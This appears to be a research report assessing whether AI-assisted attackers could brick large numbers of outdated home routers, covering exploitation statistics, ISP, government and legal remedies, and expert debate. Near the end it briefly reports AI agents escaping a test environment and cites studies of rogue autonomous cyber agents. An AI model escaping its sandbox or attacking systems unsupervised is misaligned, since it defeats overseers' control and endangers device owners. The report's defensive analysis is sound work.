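The security company VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited flaws, which draws on many more sources than CISA's list. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) analysed 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23.4% of them on or before the day the CVE record was published, down from 28.9% in 2025. The share in 2024 was 23.6%, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so there is no clear trend over the three years. Attackers exploited about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, a similar number to earlier periods.

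However, Garrity also found that the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Attackers may be getting faster with flaws that take them months to exploit, which would mostly not show up in the CISA median. The surge of new records could also explain the drop, because when there are many more new flaws, the ones attackers exploit will tend to be newer too, even if attackers take as long as ever over each one. The comparison is also between a half-year and a full year, and a half-year is a short period to judge by.

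Rapid7 (2026), another security company, concludes that exploitation has sped up sharply. It counted 146 newly published serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before, and found that the median time to a CISA listing had fallen. Lbath and colleagues used the same catalogue, so the two analyses probably disagree because they included different flaws and compared different years. Rapid7's data also end before the much more capable models of 2026.

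| Source | Measure | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from CVE record to CISA listing, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026 | Leaves out flaws that attackers exploit slowly |
| Mandiant | Average time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018–19, 5 in 2023, about minus 7 in 2025 | A few early zero-day attacks can lower it |
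| VulnCheck | Share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication | 23.6% in 2024, 28.9% in 2025, 23.4% in early 2026 | Says little about attacks after publication |
| Garrity | Median time from publication to first evidence of attack | 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 | A surge of new records can lower it |
| Rapid7 | Newly published serious flaws that attackers exploited | 71 in 2024, 146 in 2025 | Counts flaws and ends before 2026 |

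The number of exploited flaws has grown much more slowly than the number of published ones. In the first half of 2026, Garrity counted 10% more exploited flaws than in the previous six months and 45% more CVE records. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. Garrity concludes that AI's effect so far has been "real but modest". But attackers often exploit flaws months or years after publication, so they may yet exploit more of those published in 2026.

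### Two readings of the steady figures

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why attacks have not sped up even though flaws are being discovered faster. Defenders may have dealt with more flaws, and more serious ones, without falling behind. Or attackers may not yet use AI at scale, or may use it in ways that the catalogues don't record. The researchers say they can't yet distinguish between the two explanations using the records.

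Some evidence suggests that defenders have kept up. In a sample from one large disclosure programme, the median time from a private report to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The Chrome browser's developers have fixed flaws found by AI faster than others, in 16 to 26 days. But outside software projects had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk. Owners are slow too. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025.

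Good defence can hardly explain the lack of visible effects from AI attacks on outdated routers, because the makers have stopped issuing fixes. More likely, criminals are not using AI to attack these routers on a large scale, or such attacks are missing from the records.

Attackers' use of AI might not show up in the figures for time to exploitation. The attacker who took over the FortiGate firewalls used AI at almost every stage, and TuxBot's developer used it for much of the code, but neither got into devices through a newly published flaw, so neither operation would have changed those figures. AI has also increased the amount of published exploit code, though not necessarily attackers' abilities. VulnCheck (2026) reports that the number of exploits for same-year flaws rose 16.5% in 2025, with much of the growth coming from AI-generated proofs of concept, some of which do not work.

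Another possibility is that criminals already have enough exploits. Botnets such as RondoDox and JDY already succeed without a language model, and an operator who can hijack more devices than customers will pay for has little reason to work faster. In that case, the figures would stay flat even if AI let criminals produce exploits with almost no effort.

### How well the records cover home routers

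All these statistics count flaws, not devices. A flaw normally enters the data once, when someone first sees an attack on it. If attackers disabled a million routers tomorrow through a flaw that CISA had listed in 2019, every figure for time to exploitation would stay the same.

The time from publication to attack matters most when owners can install a fix. Devices past end of life generally no longer receive fixes, so an exploit that appears after three years is as dangerous to their owners as one that appears after three days. Long delays are common. The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) implies that 148 of the 495 flaws, or 30%, were more than a year old when the first evidence of an attack appeared, and 55 of those were more than four years old.

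Many flaws in routers and cameras, including some that RondoDox uses, can't appear in CVE-based statistics because they have no CVE record.

The catalogues are also incomplete for flaws that do have a record. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines on the internet to see what attackers try. In the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61, according to Garrity. The CISA median that Lbath and colleagues calculated therefore describes a selected minority of exploited flaws.

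Mandiant's data are even less representative of ordinary households. The metrics in *M-Trends 2026* (Mandiant, 2026) come from the company's own investigations of targeted attacks, and few families would hire investigators over a hijacked router. The report also warns that even in companies, routers and VPN devices typically lack the monitoring software that would record a break-in.

VulnCheck's list probably covers home routers best. In the first half of 2026, it included newly exploited flaws in products from several makers of household routers, and Garrity describes edge devices in general as highly targeted. However, they were not among the product types that attackers exploited fastest.

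A rise in first attacks on flaws that had been public for years would be stronger evidence of AI use. Until now, attackers have ignored most router flaws, presumably because writing an exploit for an uncommon model was not worth the effort. If AI removed that obstacle, many of these old flaws would start to appear on lists of exploited flaws such as VulnCheck's. Decoys that imitate old home routers would be a good way to detect the first of these attacks, including those on flaws without a CVE record.

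## Remedies that have been tried and how well they worked

Spotting an attack on old routers early is useful only if someone can still protect them. Makers, internet providers and governments have tried several remedies, mostly against botnets. Each remedy removes a different condition needed for mass failure, but few work on devices whose makers have stopped issuing fixes.

### Automatic updates

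An exploit for a known flaw fails on a device that has installed the fix. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues measured how much faster fixes spread when software updates itself. They followed 8.4 million Windows computers over five years as fixes arrived for 1,593 flaws in ten programs, including browsers and document readers. Fixes reached half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days when the software updated silently, compared with 41 days when it needed the user's help.

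Fixes took far longer to reach the last computers than the first half. For Google's Chrome browser, which updated itself throughout the study, they took 246 days to reach 90% of vulnerable computers and 447 days to reach 95%. When an exploit appeared, a median of at most 14% of vulnerable computers had the fix. A two-week difference at the halfway point would matter little to an attacker willing to prepare for months.

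Automatic updates could work better on routers than these figures suggest. Nappa and colleagues included programs that people had installed but seldom opened, while an earlier study that counted only copies of Chrome in use found 97% of them up to date within 21 days. A router is nearly always on, so it is more like a copy of Chrome in use. But Google sends Chrome's fixes directly to users, whereas a router fix may have to pass from a chip maker to a brand before owners can get it. The comparison was also observational. Several programs switched to silent updates late in the study, and other things about them may have changed at the same time.

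Organisations with technical staff are also slow to fix flaws. The Verizon study mentioned earlier covered more than 13,000 organisations. They fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop. The security company Qualys supplied over a billion repair records for the analysis (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Qualys sells tools for managing such flaws, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted research on flaws, so AI does not explain the decline. Households would probably do worse unless their routers update themselves.

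A fix also does not remove an attacker who is already inside the device. When MikroTik released its fixes in September 2026, it added a check that looks for known signs of a break-in each time the router starts, disables suspicious settings and warns the owner. For the first time, it also sent an alert to the phones of customers who had its app. CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stop the attacks it had observed, but warned that the check recognises only some traces of a break-in.

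The channel that delivers updates is also a risk, as the CrowdStrike failure showed. Nappa and colleagues recommend that software makers share one or a few update channels, because a typical Windows user had to deal with 14. That would shorten the patch gap but make more devices depend on each channel. A maker can limit accidents by sending an update to 1% of its devices and waiting a day before sending it to the rest, but the other 99% stay unfixed for that day, and an attacker who controlled the channel could skip the wait.

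### Warning owners and quarantining devices

Internet providers can take a hijacked device away from a botnet operator before the operator decides to disable it, though this doesn't remove the flaw.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested two ways of getting customers to clean up infected devices, working with a European internet provider that had several million customers. They randomly assigned customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, emailed the second and told the third nothing for 14 days. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 websites, such as online banking and webmail, and trying to visit any other site brought up a page of clean-up instructions. They could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, but anyone quarantined twice within 30 days lost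 that option.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine with an older message, not randomised | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Business customers, no warning, not randomised | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine helped, though the groups were small and the gap of 18 percentage points between quarantine and no warning has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 33 points. Email made no detectable difference.

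Almost three-quarters of the customers who were not notified also got rid of the infection. Restarting a device removes Mirai, and about 37% of the infections in this group disappeared within an hour, so many owners probably removed the malware by switching the device off. Business customers may have done this less often because they keep equipment running. Malware that can survive a restart, such as TuxBot, would presumably be much harder to remove by accident.

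Only five of the 97 customers in the earlier, non-randomised group showed signs of reinfection during the following five months. This was surprising because Mirai reinfected real vulnerable devices within minutes when the researchers put them online in a laboratory. Many customers had also only run antivirus software on their PCs, which has no effect on an infected camera. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations for the low rate but found none satisfactory.

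Removing malware can't contain a worm that reinfects devices quickly. Mirai initially doubled every 75 minutes, which corresponds to an infection rate of about 0.55 an hour in the epidemic equation. Clearing half of the infected devices every 26 hours corresponds to a clean-up rate of only about 0.027 an hour. At those rates, about 95% of vulnerable devices would still be infected at any moment. Quarantine is therefore better suited to botnets that grow slowly, and it would come too late if an attacker disabled each device on arrival.

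Providers also have to know which customers are infected. The daily reports this provider relied on listed only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could see with a network telescope.

Some owners can't follow the instructions they receive. According to *Am I Infected?* (2025), Bouwmeester, Rodriguez and colleagues watched remotely as 17 customers of a provider tried to clean infected devices, and only four completed every step. The paper also describes a website where people can check their own connection without a provider's help, but the site reaches only those who think to look.

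### Japan's search for insecure devices

Japan's NOTICE programme, which began in February 2019, looks for vulnerable devices across the country before anyone hijacks them. A change in the law let NICT, a state research institute, run the survey, which includes test logins that would normally count as unauthorised access. Parliament first allowed these logins for five years and removed the time limit in 2023.

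NICT scans the addresses of participating providers, identifies the devices that respond, and tries about 600 common combinations of username and password. When one works, NICT tells the provider, which contacts the customer. By December 2023 the programme covered 82 providers and about 112 million addresses. *The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years* (Eto and Kasama, 2025) reports that the monthly number of devices with weak passwords on two remote-login services fell 32%, from 2,005 in December 2020 to 1,365 in December 2023.

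That figure is hard to interpret. December 2020 was the peak, so almost any later month would look better, and there was no comparison group of owners who received no warning. People also replace old devices without being warned. But newly connected devices kept adding to the count, so owners must have fixed or removed more than the 640 devices that the totals imply.

Since 2024 NICT has also looked for firmware with known flaws. It compares each device's responses with a database rather than testing the flaws themselves, so its counts have the same weaknesses as other scans. In April 2025 it found 4,119 devices with serious firmware flaws and 14,667 with weak passwords, according to *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況* (Eto, 2025), a presentation to a government committee. Eto reports that the number of vulnerable devices repeatedly falls after a round of warnings and then levels off, leaving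 some still vulnerable.

A user study helps explain why some people don't act on warnings about their devices. Takashima (2026), in the NICT presentation *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか*, reports that only 5% of participants picked out the warning email as something that concerned them. About half didn't notice it, and around 40% noticed it but took it for spam or thought it irrelevant. Providers told NICT that businesses respond quickly, that households are hard to reach, and that customers can't act unless the warning identifies the device.

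They also said they can't send a warning where no remedy exists. A provider could advise the owner of an end-of-life router to buy a new one, but a new router costs money and the advice is easy to ignore, so warnings are least effective for end-of-life devices, which most need them.

### What providers can do without the owner

The biggest improvements in Japan came when a company acted on its customers' behalf. One provider of internet service to apartment buildings had installed routers with a flaw in their settings page, and anyone on the internet could open that page. In June 2024 the provider blocked outside access to it. The number of vulnerable routers that NICT could find fell from 13,939 in May to 1,295 in June, a 91% drop, and stayed near that level through August.

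Blocking access removes the first condition, exposure, even if the maker never releases a fix. In the earlier example, a similar block would reduce the number of devices that fail from 300,000 to about 28,000. The flaw remains, however, so a hijacked computer inside the building could still attack the router. Providers also can't block every service, since some customers use them.

Providers can also install fixes remotely. In March 2022 NICT logged in to more than 4,000 devices at a single provider, which turned out to be one model of modem that the provider had supplied. The maker wrote corrected firmware, and the provider had installed it by early May. Many owners take years to do the same, though a worm spreads faster than a two-month repair. In another case, the number of infected home routers of one Japanese make fell from about 6,000 to 2,000 after the maker distributed a fix and NICT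 began sending warnings, but nobody can tell how much each contributed.

All this depends on the provider being willing to act and having some control over the device. Noroozian points out in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that many exploited devices are the providers' own routers, which gives providers the means and a reason to act. But quarantine is costly, mostly because customers who lose their connection call for help. Providers bear that cost, while the benefit goes largely to the victims of botnet attacks elsewhere. *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022) cites research that found Dutch providers put most of their effort into prevention and warnings and less into clean-up.

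Remote control also brings back a single point of failure. The attacker who disabled Viasat's modems used the same kind of management system that lets a provider repair thousands of routers in a day. Providers that rely on such a system need to protect it at least as well as the routers and keep a way to recover devices that can no longer connect to it.

### Court-authorised clean-ups

American authorities have changed settings on private citizens' routers. Since 2016, US court rules have let a judge issue a single warrant for hijacked computers in five or more federal districts. The FBI used this power against the KV botnet to delete the malware from infected routers and block their contact with the botnet. In early 2024 it did much the same to routers that Russian military intelligence was using, and temporarily changed their firewall rules to block remote access to their management pages.

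Like quarantine, these operations take devices away from a botnet operator who might later disable them. They don't need the owner to read an email. But the effect can be short-lived. The Justice Department said restarting a router would undo the protection against KV and leave the router open to reinfection unless the owner took further steps. Many of those routers were past end of life, so the FBI had no fix to install. The main part of KV collapsed, but its JDY branch survived.

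The legal objection is that the state is searching and altering the property of people who have done nothing wrong, usually before telling them. Civil liberties groups opposed the 2016 rule change partly for this reason. A mistake could also disable the routers the operation was meant to protect. The FBI tested its commands on the affected models first, which is practical for a botnet confined to a few models but much harder for one spread over hundreds. An American warrant gives no authority over routers in other countries, where most of a global botnet is likely to be.

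These intrusions would be reasonable against a botnet that threatens hospitals or power supplies, but they are a poor routine substitute for replacing the routers.

### Laws on support and replacement

Attackers can no longer exploit an end-of-life device once it has been replaced. In February 2026, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to replace their unsupported edge devices. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies had three months to list the devices. They have a year to remove those already past end of support, 18 months to remove all that they have identified, and two years to set up a process for identifying devices before their support ends. CISA and the White House budget office track progress, but CISA can't fine an agency that misses a deadline.

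The first removals are not due until February 2027, so it is too early to judge the results. The order does not apply to companies or households, though CISA encourages other organisations to follow it. Most households also lack the budgets and inventories that agencies have.

Other laws deal mainly with new products.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach devices already sold? |
|---|---|---|
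| US order on edge devices | In force, with removals due from February 2027 | Yes, but only in federal civilian agencies |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since September 2026, main duties from December 2027 | Reporting duties do; the main duties generally do not |
| UK product security law | In force since April 2024 | No |
| US restrictions on imported routers | In force for new models since March 2026 | No |
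| Japan's security standard | In force, dating from 2019 | No |

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will do the most to lengthen support for connected devices. From December 2027, makers will have to provide security updates for as long as people can be expected to use a product, normally at least five years. Products sold before then are exempt unless the maker substantially modifies them. Makers must already report flaws that attackers are exploiting, including in older products, but a company that has stopped monitoring an old model may never learn of an attack on it.

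Britain's law bans default passwords that are the same on every device or easy to guess. It also requires makers to accept reports of flaws and to state how long they will provide updates. It sets no minimum period, so a maker can comply by promising updates for only a very short time. The US restrictions stop regulators from approving new foreign-made consumer routers without an exemption. They address fears about foreign control, and they let people keep using the routers they own. The restrictions could delay the replacement of old routers if they make new ones scarcer or more expensive.

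Japan has had such rules the longest. Its 2019 standard requires connected equipment to control access, to prompt owners to change a shared default password or come with a unique one, and to accept firmware updates. Takashima reports that fewer than 10% of the weak-password devices NICT found in December 2025 were launched after the standard, and presents this as proof that it works. The figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much effect the standard had without knowing what share of all devices in use were launched after it.

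Makers can meet a standard without solving the problem. By January 2025 NICT had found weak passwords on 57 models launched since 2020, and 45 of those had been certified. Some let the owner postpone the password change, while others accepted short, simple passwords. Japan's government is now revising the standard. Even a perfect standard would take many years to work, because it would improve the devices in use only as fast as people replace them.

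### AI for defence

AI can help defenders find flaws before attackers do and write the fixes. Lbath and colleagues found that by October 2025 AI agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human help. There is much less evidence on how good the patches are than on how well the agents find flaws. The researchers also graded 15 proposed defences and found the best evidence for established secure design practices and the least for defences built on language models.

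Finding more flaws makes devices safer only if the fixes arrive, and the disclosure records show no sign that they are arriving sooner. Older research that Lbath and colleagues cite also found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. The evidence from human searches is mixed on whether flaws will run out once AI has searched existing code, as some people expect. Flaws became rarer in the OpenBSD operating system after years of inspection, but another study of mature software found no clear decline.

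Finding a flaw with AI doesn't get it fixed on devices past end of life. Even if AI writes a working patch, the maker won't distribute it, and many devices accept only firmware that the maker has approved. Whoever finds the flaw can still ask internet providers to block access to the vulnerable service, which doesn't require updating the device.

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by limiting access to their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners after the model had found thousands of serious flaws. CERT Polska found the MikroTik flaws through an OpenAI programme that gives government agencies access to its models. Early access helped CERT Polska find the flaws, but its benefit was limited because the published fixes revealed some of them.

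Restricting access to the most capable models probably gives defenders only a short head start. Agents could already find and patch flaws unaided before the restricted models existed, and open-weight models have tended to catch up within months. A few months is enough to protect most users of a browser that updates itself, but it may protect hardly anyone whose router has to be updated by hand. Owners of routers that no longer receive updates gain only a little more time to replace them. Nobody has measured whether the restrictions have reduced attacks.

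AI may be more useful to owners of old devices for identifying what they have. Early in the NOTICE programme, NICT could log in to a group of devices but couldn't tell what they were, so it couldn't warn anyone. After some became infected, NICT traced the company that installed them and learned that they were flow meters connected through mobile routers. The installer then dealt with the problem, and by March 2024 NICT's scans found none still open.

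## Why experts find the scenario plausible or overstated

Experts mostly agree that outdated routers and cameras are easy to attack and hard to fix. They disagree about how much AI helps attackers and whether anyone would want to disable large numbers of these devices. Some who warn of the danger sell security products. Most of the arguments concern cyberattacks in general, so some apply to old routers better than others.

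### How much an attacker needs AI

Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argued in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, that AI gives ordinary criminals abilities that used to be rare, because it reduces the skill, cost and time needed to exploit flaws. In their view, an AI agent only has to excel in speed, scale, scope or sophistication, without having to beat the best human hackers. Scope probably matters most for old routers, because each exploit may be simple but someone has to adapt it to many models. The three described their forecasts as speculation.

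Later evidence supports part of their case. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. It found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 organisations published 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. Extra spending may explain much of the rise, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily inspected program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

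An attacker who uses N-days starts with flaws that others have already found, so the result on exploit writing matters more here. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that people would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks if those abilities became widely available. Owners of unsupported devices can't patch at all. However, none of the benchmarks focused on router firmware, which AI agents struggled badly with in *ReproBench*.

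Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that better tools don't automatically lead to more attacks. Attackers use the easiest method that works, and for most of them phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws already do. Saxe notes that free chatbots and deepfake tools led to fewer scams and less misinformation than many people predicted. A reader replied that reported losses from internet crime rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Losses were already rising before capable chatbots existed, so these totals don't show how much AI contributed.

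Botnet records support Saxe. Secure Blink's *A 9.8-CVSS vulnerability dormant since 2018 now arming a 174-CVE DDoS arsenal* reports that the security company Bitsight counted 174 flaws that the RondoDox botnet's operators had used by February 2026, about three times the 56 that Trend Micro had counted in autumn 2025. ModemGuides' *Routers Named the #1 Riskiest Device on Networks in 2026* cites Lumen data showing that in early March 2026 the JackSkid botnet gained more than 150,000 victims a day and Mossad more than 100,000. These figures probably count some devices more than once, because two weeks at those rates would add 3.5 million devices, more than the roughly three million that US authorities reported for JackSkid, Mossad and two other botnets together. Even so, the operators clearly had no shortage of devices.

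Tay and colleagues estimated that a million devices were vulnerable, and attackers would not need AI to exploit them. The team used only 54 exploits, and one router model accounted for more than 150,000 of the devices. Collecting the exploits and the matching lists of affected models took about 15 person-months. AI could cut that labour considerably, but a patient attacker could do the work without it.

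AI would matter more for uncommon devices. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) suggests that some companies with old software have underinvested in security because they assumed attackers would not bother with them. Owners of rare routers have likewise been protected because attacking them wasn't worth the effort, but AI could change that by making exploits easier to develop. Saxe asks what attackers could do with new AI models that they couldn't do before. One possible answer is disabling devices from dozens of makers at once, but that would appeal only to someone who wants destruction.

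### Warnings from companies that sell replacements

Cisco, which makes routers and firewalls, had early access to the AI model Mythos Preview. In *Shields up* (2026), it predicts that such models will greatly reduce the skill needed for some attacks and leave owners of end-of-life devices with "no good remediation options". It advises owners to replace any device they can't patch.

The security company Sophos, which sells firewalls, gives similar advice. McKerchar's *The vulnerability flood is here. Here's what it means* describes a five-year campaign in which Chinese state-backed groups attacked firewalls and other edge devices. Forgotten devices gave the groups effectively permanent footholds. The article also promotes Sophos's automatic fixes, which McKerchar says reach 99.41% of customers' firewalls. *Preparing Your Networks for the "AI Storm"* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance guide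 sponsored by Cisco, also recommends replacing end-of-life equipment and installing fixes within hours.

The companies' commercial interest doesn't make their advice to replace old equipment wrong. CISA, which has nothing to sell, ordered US agencies to replace the same kind of equipment. But the companies' evidence is mostly about spying and break-ins, in which attackers want devices to keep working. Replacement also wouldn't stop many of these break-ins. In the 661 cases that Sophos investigated for its 2026 report, attackers got in by exploiting flaws 16% of the time and by guessing passwords 15.6% of the time.

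Cisco also wants to stop giving every minor flaw its own CVE record, partly because detailed records help attackers. The change would spare security teams some work, but it would also benefit manufacturers with many flaws to disclose. Public lists already omit many vulnerable models, and the change would leave device owners with even less information.

Internet providers can also protect unsupported devices that have not been replaced, by blocking outside access to a vulnerable service. One provider in Japan did this successfully. The claim that nobody can protect these devices in time is therefore too strong, although the provider has to know which service to block and be willing to do it.

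### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, an essay for the national security site Lawfare, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that AI helps defenders more than attackers because attackers rely on deception, defenders rely on detection, and language models are better at detection. Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at Georgia Tech, points to a Chinese state-backed group that used Claude against about 30 targets and failed against most of them. Another group used AI to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, but it needed more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, hackers working without AI had stolen more than 15 times as much data.

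The essay appeared one day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and its claim that language models struggle to write original exploits has not held up well. The argument also depends on a defender watching the network. Hardly anyone monitors a home router, so an attacker needs little deception to break into one. Maschmeyer accepts much of this, predicting that poorly protected targets will suffer most and that defenders will benefit only if they fix the flaws AI finds. The essay therefore gives good reason to doubt the threat of AI-driven attacks on well-defended networks, but little reason to doubt the threat to old routers.

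Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, also published by Lawfare, uses the same distinction to argue that the danger is real. Spies need deception because they want to stay hidden in particular networks, but widespread flaws matter more to attackers who don't care much what they hit, such as virus writers, ransomware gangs and states that want large-scale disruption. Healey expects AI-run defences to protect big organisations first and usually to leave out home routers.

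Healey is a researcher at Columbia University with no product to sell, but personal experience may influence this view. Healey helped an investment bank recover from the Slammer worm, which led the bank to disconnect from the internet for a week. The essay acknowledges that people who lived through those worms tend to worry more than scholars of international affairs.

### What the lack of a disaster shows

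Healey writes that the gap between a flaw's disclosure and the first confirmed attack has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years. The records that Lbath and colleagues analysed show no such fall. Garrity concluded in mid-2026 that AI's ability to find flaws had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". Attackers had exploited one of the 126 published flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic's search. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about exploited flaws, so it has little commercial reason to play down the threat.

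Steady figures in these records are fairly good evidence that criminals have not yet transformed their methods, but weak evidence that no one is secretly preparing a mass attack. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic noticed the Chinese campaign only because the attackers used its service. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately avoids that kind of monitoring.

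Another sceptic, John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI, points to the damage from past attacks. He told Transformer, in *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack so far, caused $10 billion in damage, and that very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions. RUSI's *AI and Cyber* quotes James Lewis, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, who says that, as analysis, the idea of cyber catastrophe is "entirely imaginary". Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, expects familiar tactics to become more effective rather than a dramatic new kind of attack to emerge.

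The historical average depends on which years one counts. Healey cites an estimate that worms caused more than $250 billion in losses (in 2025 dollars) between 1999 and 2004, or over $40 billion a year. Most computers then shared easily exploited flaws that many owners had not fixed. Old routers are in a similar position today, although they come from more makers. An attack that disabled several hundred thousand routers would also be worth preventing even if it barely affected the national economy, because it would be a serious problem for their owners.

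Schneier told Transformer "I'm not worried", reasoning that defenders who find flaws can fix them. That reasoning doesn't apply to devices whose makers have stopped issuing fixes. In an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan wrote that "a few years of constant hacks" might come before defenders gained the advantage.

### Limits on the reach and the harm

Differences between device models, address sharing and hidden firmware versions would limit how many devices fail. These are good reasons to doubt that one attack could disable most of the world's old devices, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could disable a single provider's identical routers. Kimwolf and JackSkid also reportedly reached devices behind firewalls.

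Many devices would also recover after a restart, especially since AI seems better at crashing them than at taking control of them. But the attacker could repeat the attack until someone filtered the traffic.

Most households could still make calls and look up what had happened, because mobile networks don't depend on home routers. Mobile service would help much less in rural areas with poor coverage, where many of the 2023 victims lived, or for businesses whose payment terminals and alarms connect through the failed router. It also wouldn't speed up the delivery of replacement routers.

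### Who would do it

Most criminals have good reason not to disable the routers they hijack. According to HeroDevs, two services that US authorities shut down in May 2025 rented out hijacked old routers by the month. Spies want working devices too, and Security Affairs' *4,300+ Outdated Routers Hijacked in Stealthy Spy Infrastructure by AryStinger malware* describes malware that quietly collected information through outdated routers. A mass failure would therefore probably require an unusual attacker, or a mistake like the one at Deutsche Telekom.

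A state at war has the clearest motive to cause mass failure. The Viasat attack shows that a government may disable civilian equipment to help a military operation. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects, partly because attackers could not predict the results or find enough experts. Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. Maschmeyer thinks states will use cyberattacks less as defences improve, but some may gamble on one dramatic strike.

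A war makes deliberate mass failure more likely, but not necessarily through known flaws in old routers. These routers are scattered across many countries, which makes them an awkward military target. An attacker could select those in one country, but couldn't easily predict which homes or services would lose their connections. Taking over a large provider's management system, as the attacker did at Viasat, would disable more equipment in the right place without requiring a collection of exploits.

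A vandal doesn't need a predictable result or a profit. The creators of BrickerBot and Silex both set out to destroy insecure devices. People like them have probably lacked skill and time more than motive, so AI could increase their reach more than it would a government's. So far, though, the FortiGate attacker and TuxBot's developer have both had trouble getting exploits to work even with AI's help. Better models could solve that problem.

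An extortionist would have trouble making money from bricked home routers. Most owners would rather buy a new router than pay a ransom, and paying could not restore a device damaged beyond remote repair. Threatening an internet provider makes more sense. An attacker could disable a few thousand customers' routers as a demonstration and demand money to spare the rest. None of the large router outages described earlier is known to have involved such a demand. An extortionist also has a reason not to disable every router, because doing so would remove the threat that might make the provider pay.

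There is little evidence on whether AI agents might attack devices without instructions. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues) examines what would happen if AI systems could plan and sustain cyber operations themselves. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants advised a simulated US government during a global cyberattack by rogue agents. The exercises assumed the attack and tested the response, so they don't show how likely such an attack is. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 show that unsupervised break-ins can happen, but nobody has reported an agent that set out to disable routers.

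### An illustrative estimate

The chain of conditions gives a rough estimate of how many devices such an attack could brick. It starts with the 1.04 million visible devices from the study by Tay and colleagues and assumes an attacker has already decided to destroy as many as possible. Each row of the table applies to the devices remaining after the row above.

| Assumption | Low | High | Devices left | Basis |
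|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search engine's entry is correct and current | 24% | 70% | 250,000–728,000 | Worst and best of the ten models that Wang and colleagues checked |
| Outsiders can reach the flawed service without the owner's password | 20% | 80% | 50,000–582,000 | Guess |
| The flaw is present and the exploit works on the installed firmware | 40% | 78% | 20,000–454,000 | Low: guess; high: hand check of emulator results |
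| The exploit gives control instead of only a crash | 18% | 54% | 3,600–245,000 | Low: emulator results; high: guess about AI |
| The attempt to brick the device succeeds | 30% | 90% | 1,100–221,000 | Guess |
| The attack reaches the device before anyone stops it | 30% | 90% | 300–199,000 | Guess |

The 40% in the third row is close to the security company Forescout's finding that nearly 40% of one maker's exposed routers were still vulnerable to flaws similar to ones identified two years earlier. That maker had issued fixes, so the comparison is loose. The 18% in the fourth row is the share of emulator hits that gave the tester control. The high value assumes that AI could turn 44% of the remaining crashes into control, the rate at which Mythos Preview turned crashes into full exploits in the Windows test. Nobody has shown that it could do this on routers.

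The result is between about 300 and 200,000 bricked devices. The low figure is smaller than the 4,000 claimed for Silex, and the high figure is close to the lower estimates of the 2023 Windstream loss. Either extreme is unlikely because it requires every assumption to err in the same direction. The geometric mean is about 8,000 devices, which is roughly twice the number of routers in the AryStinger network and far below the number of modems lost in the Viasat attack.

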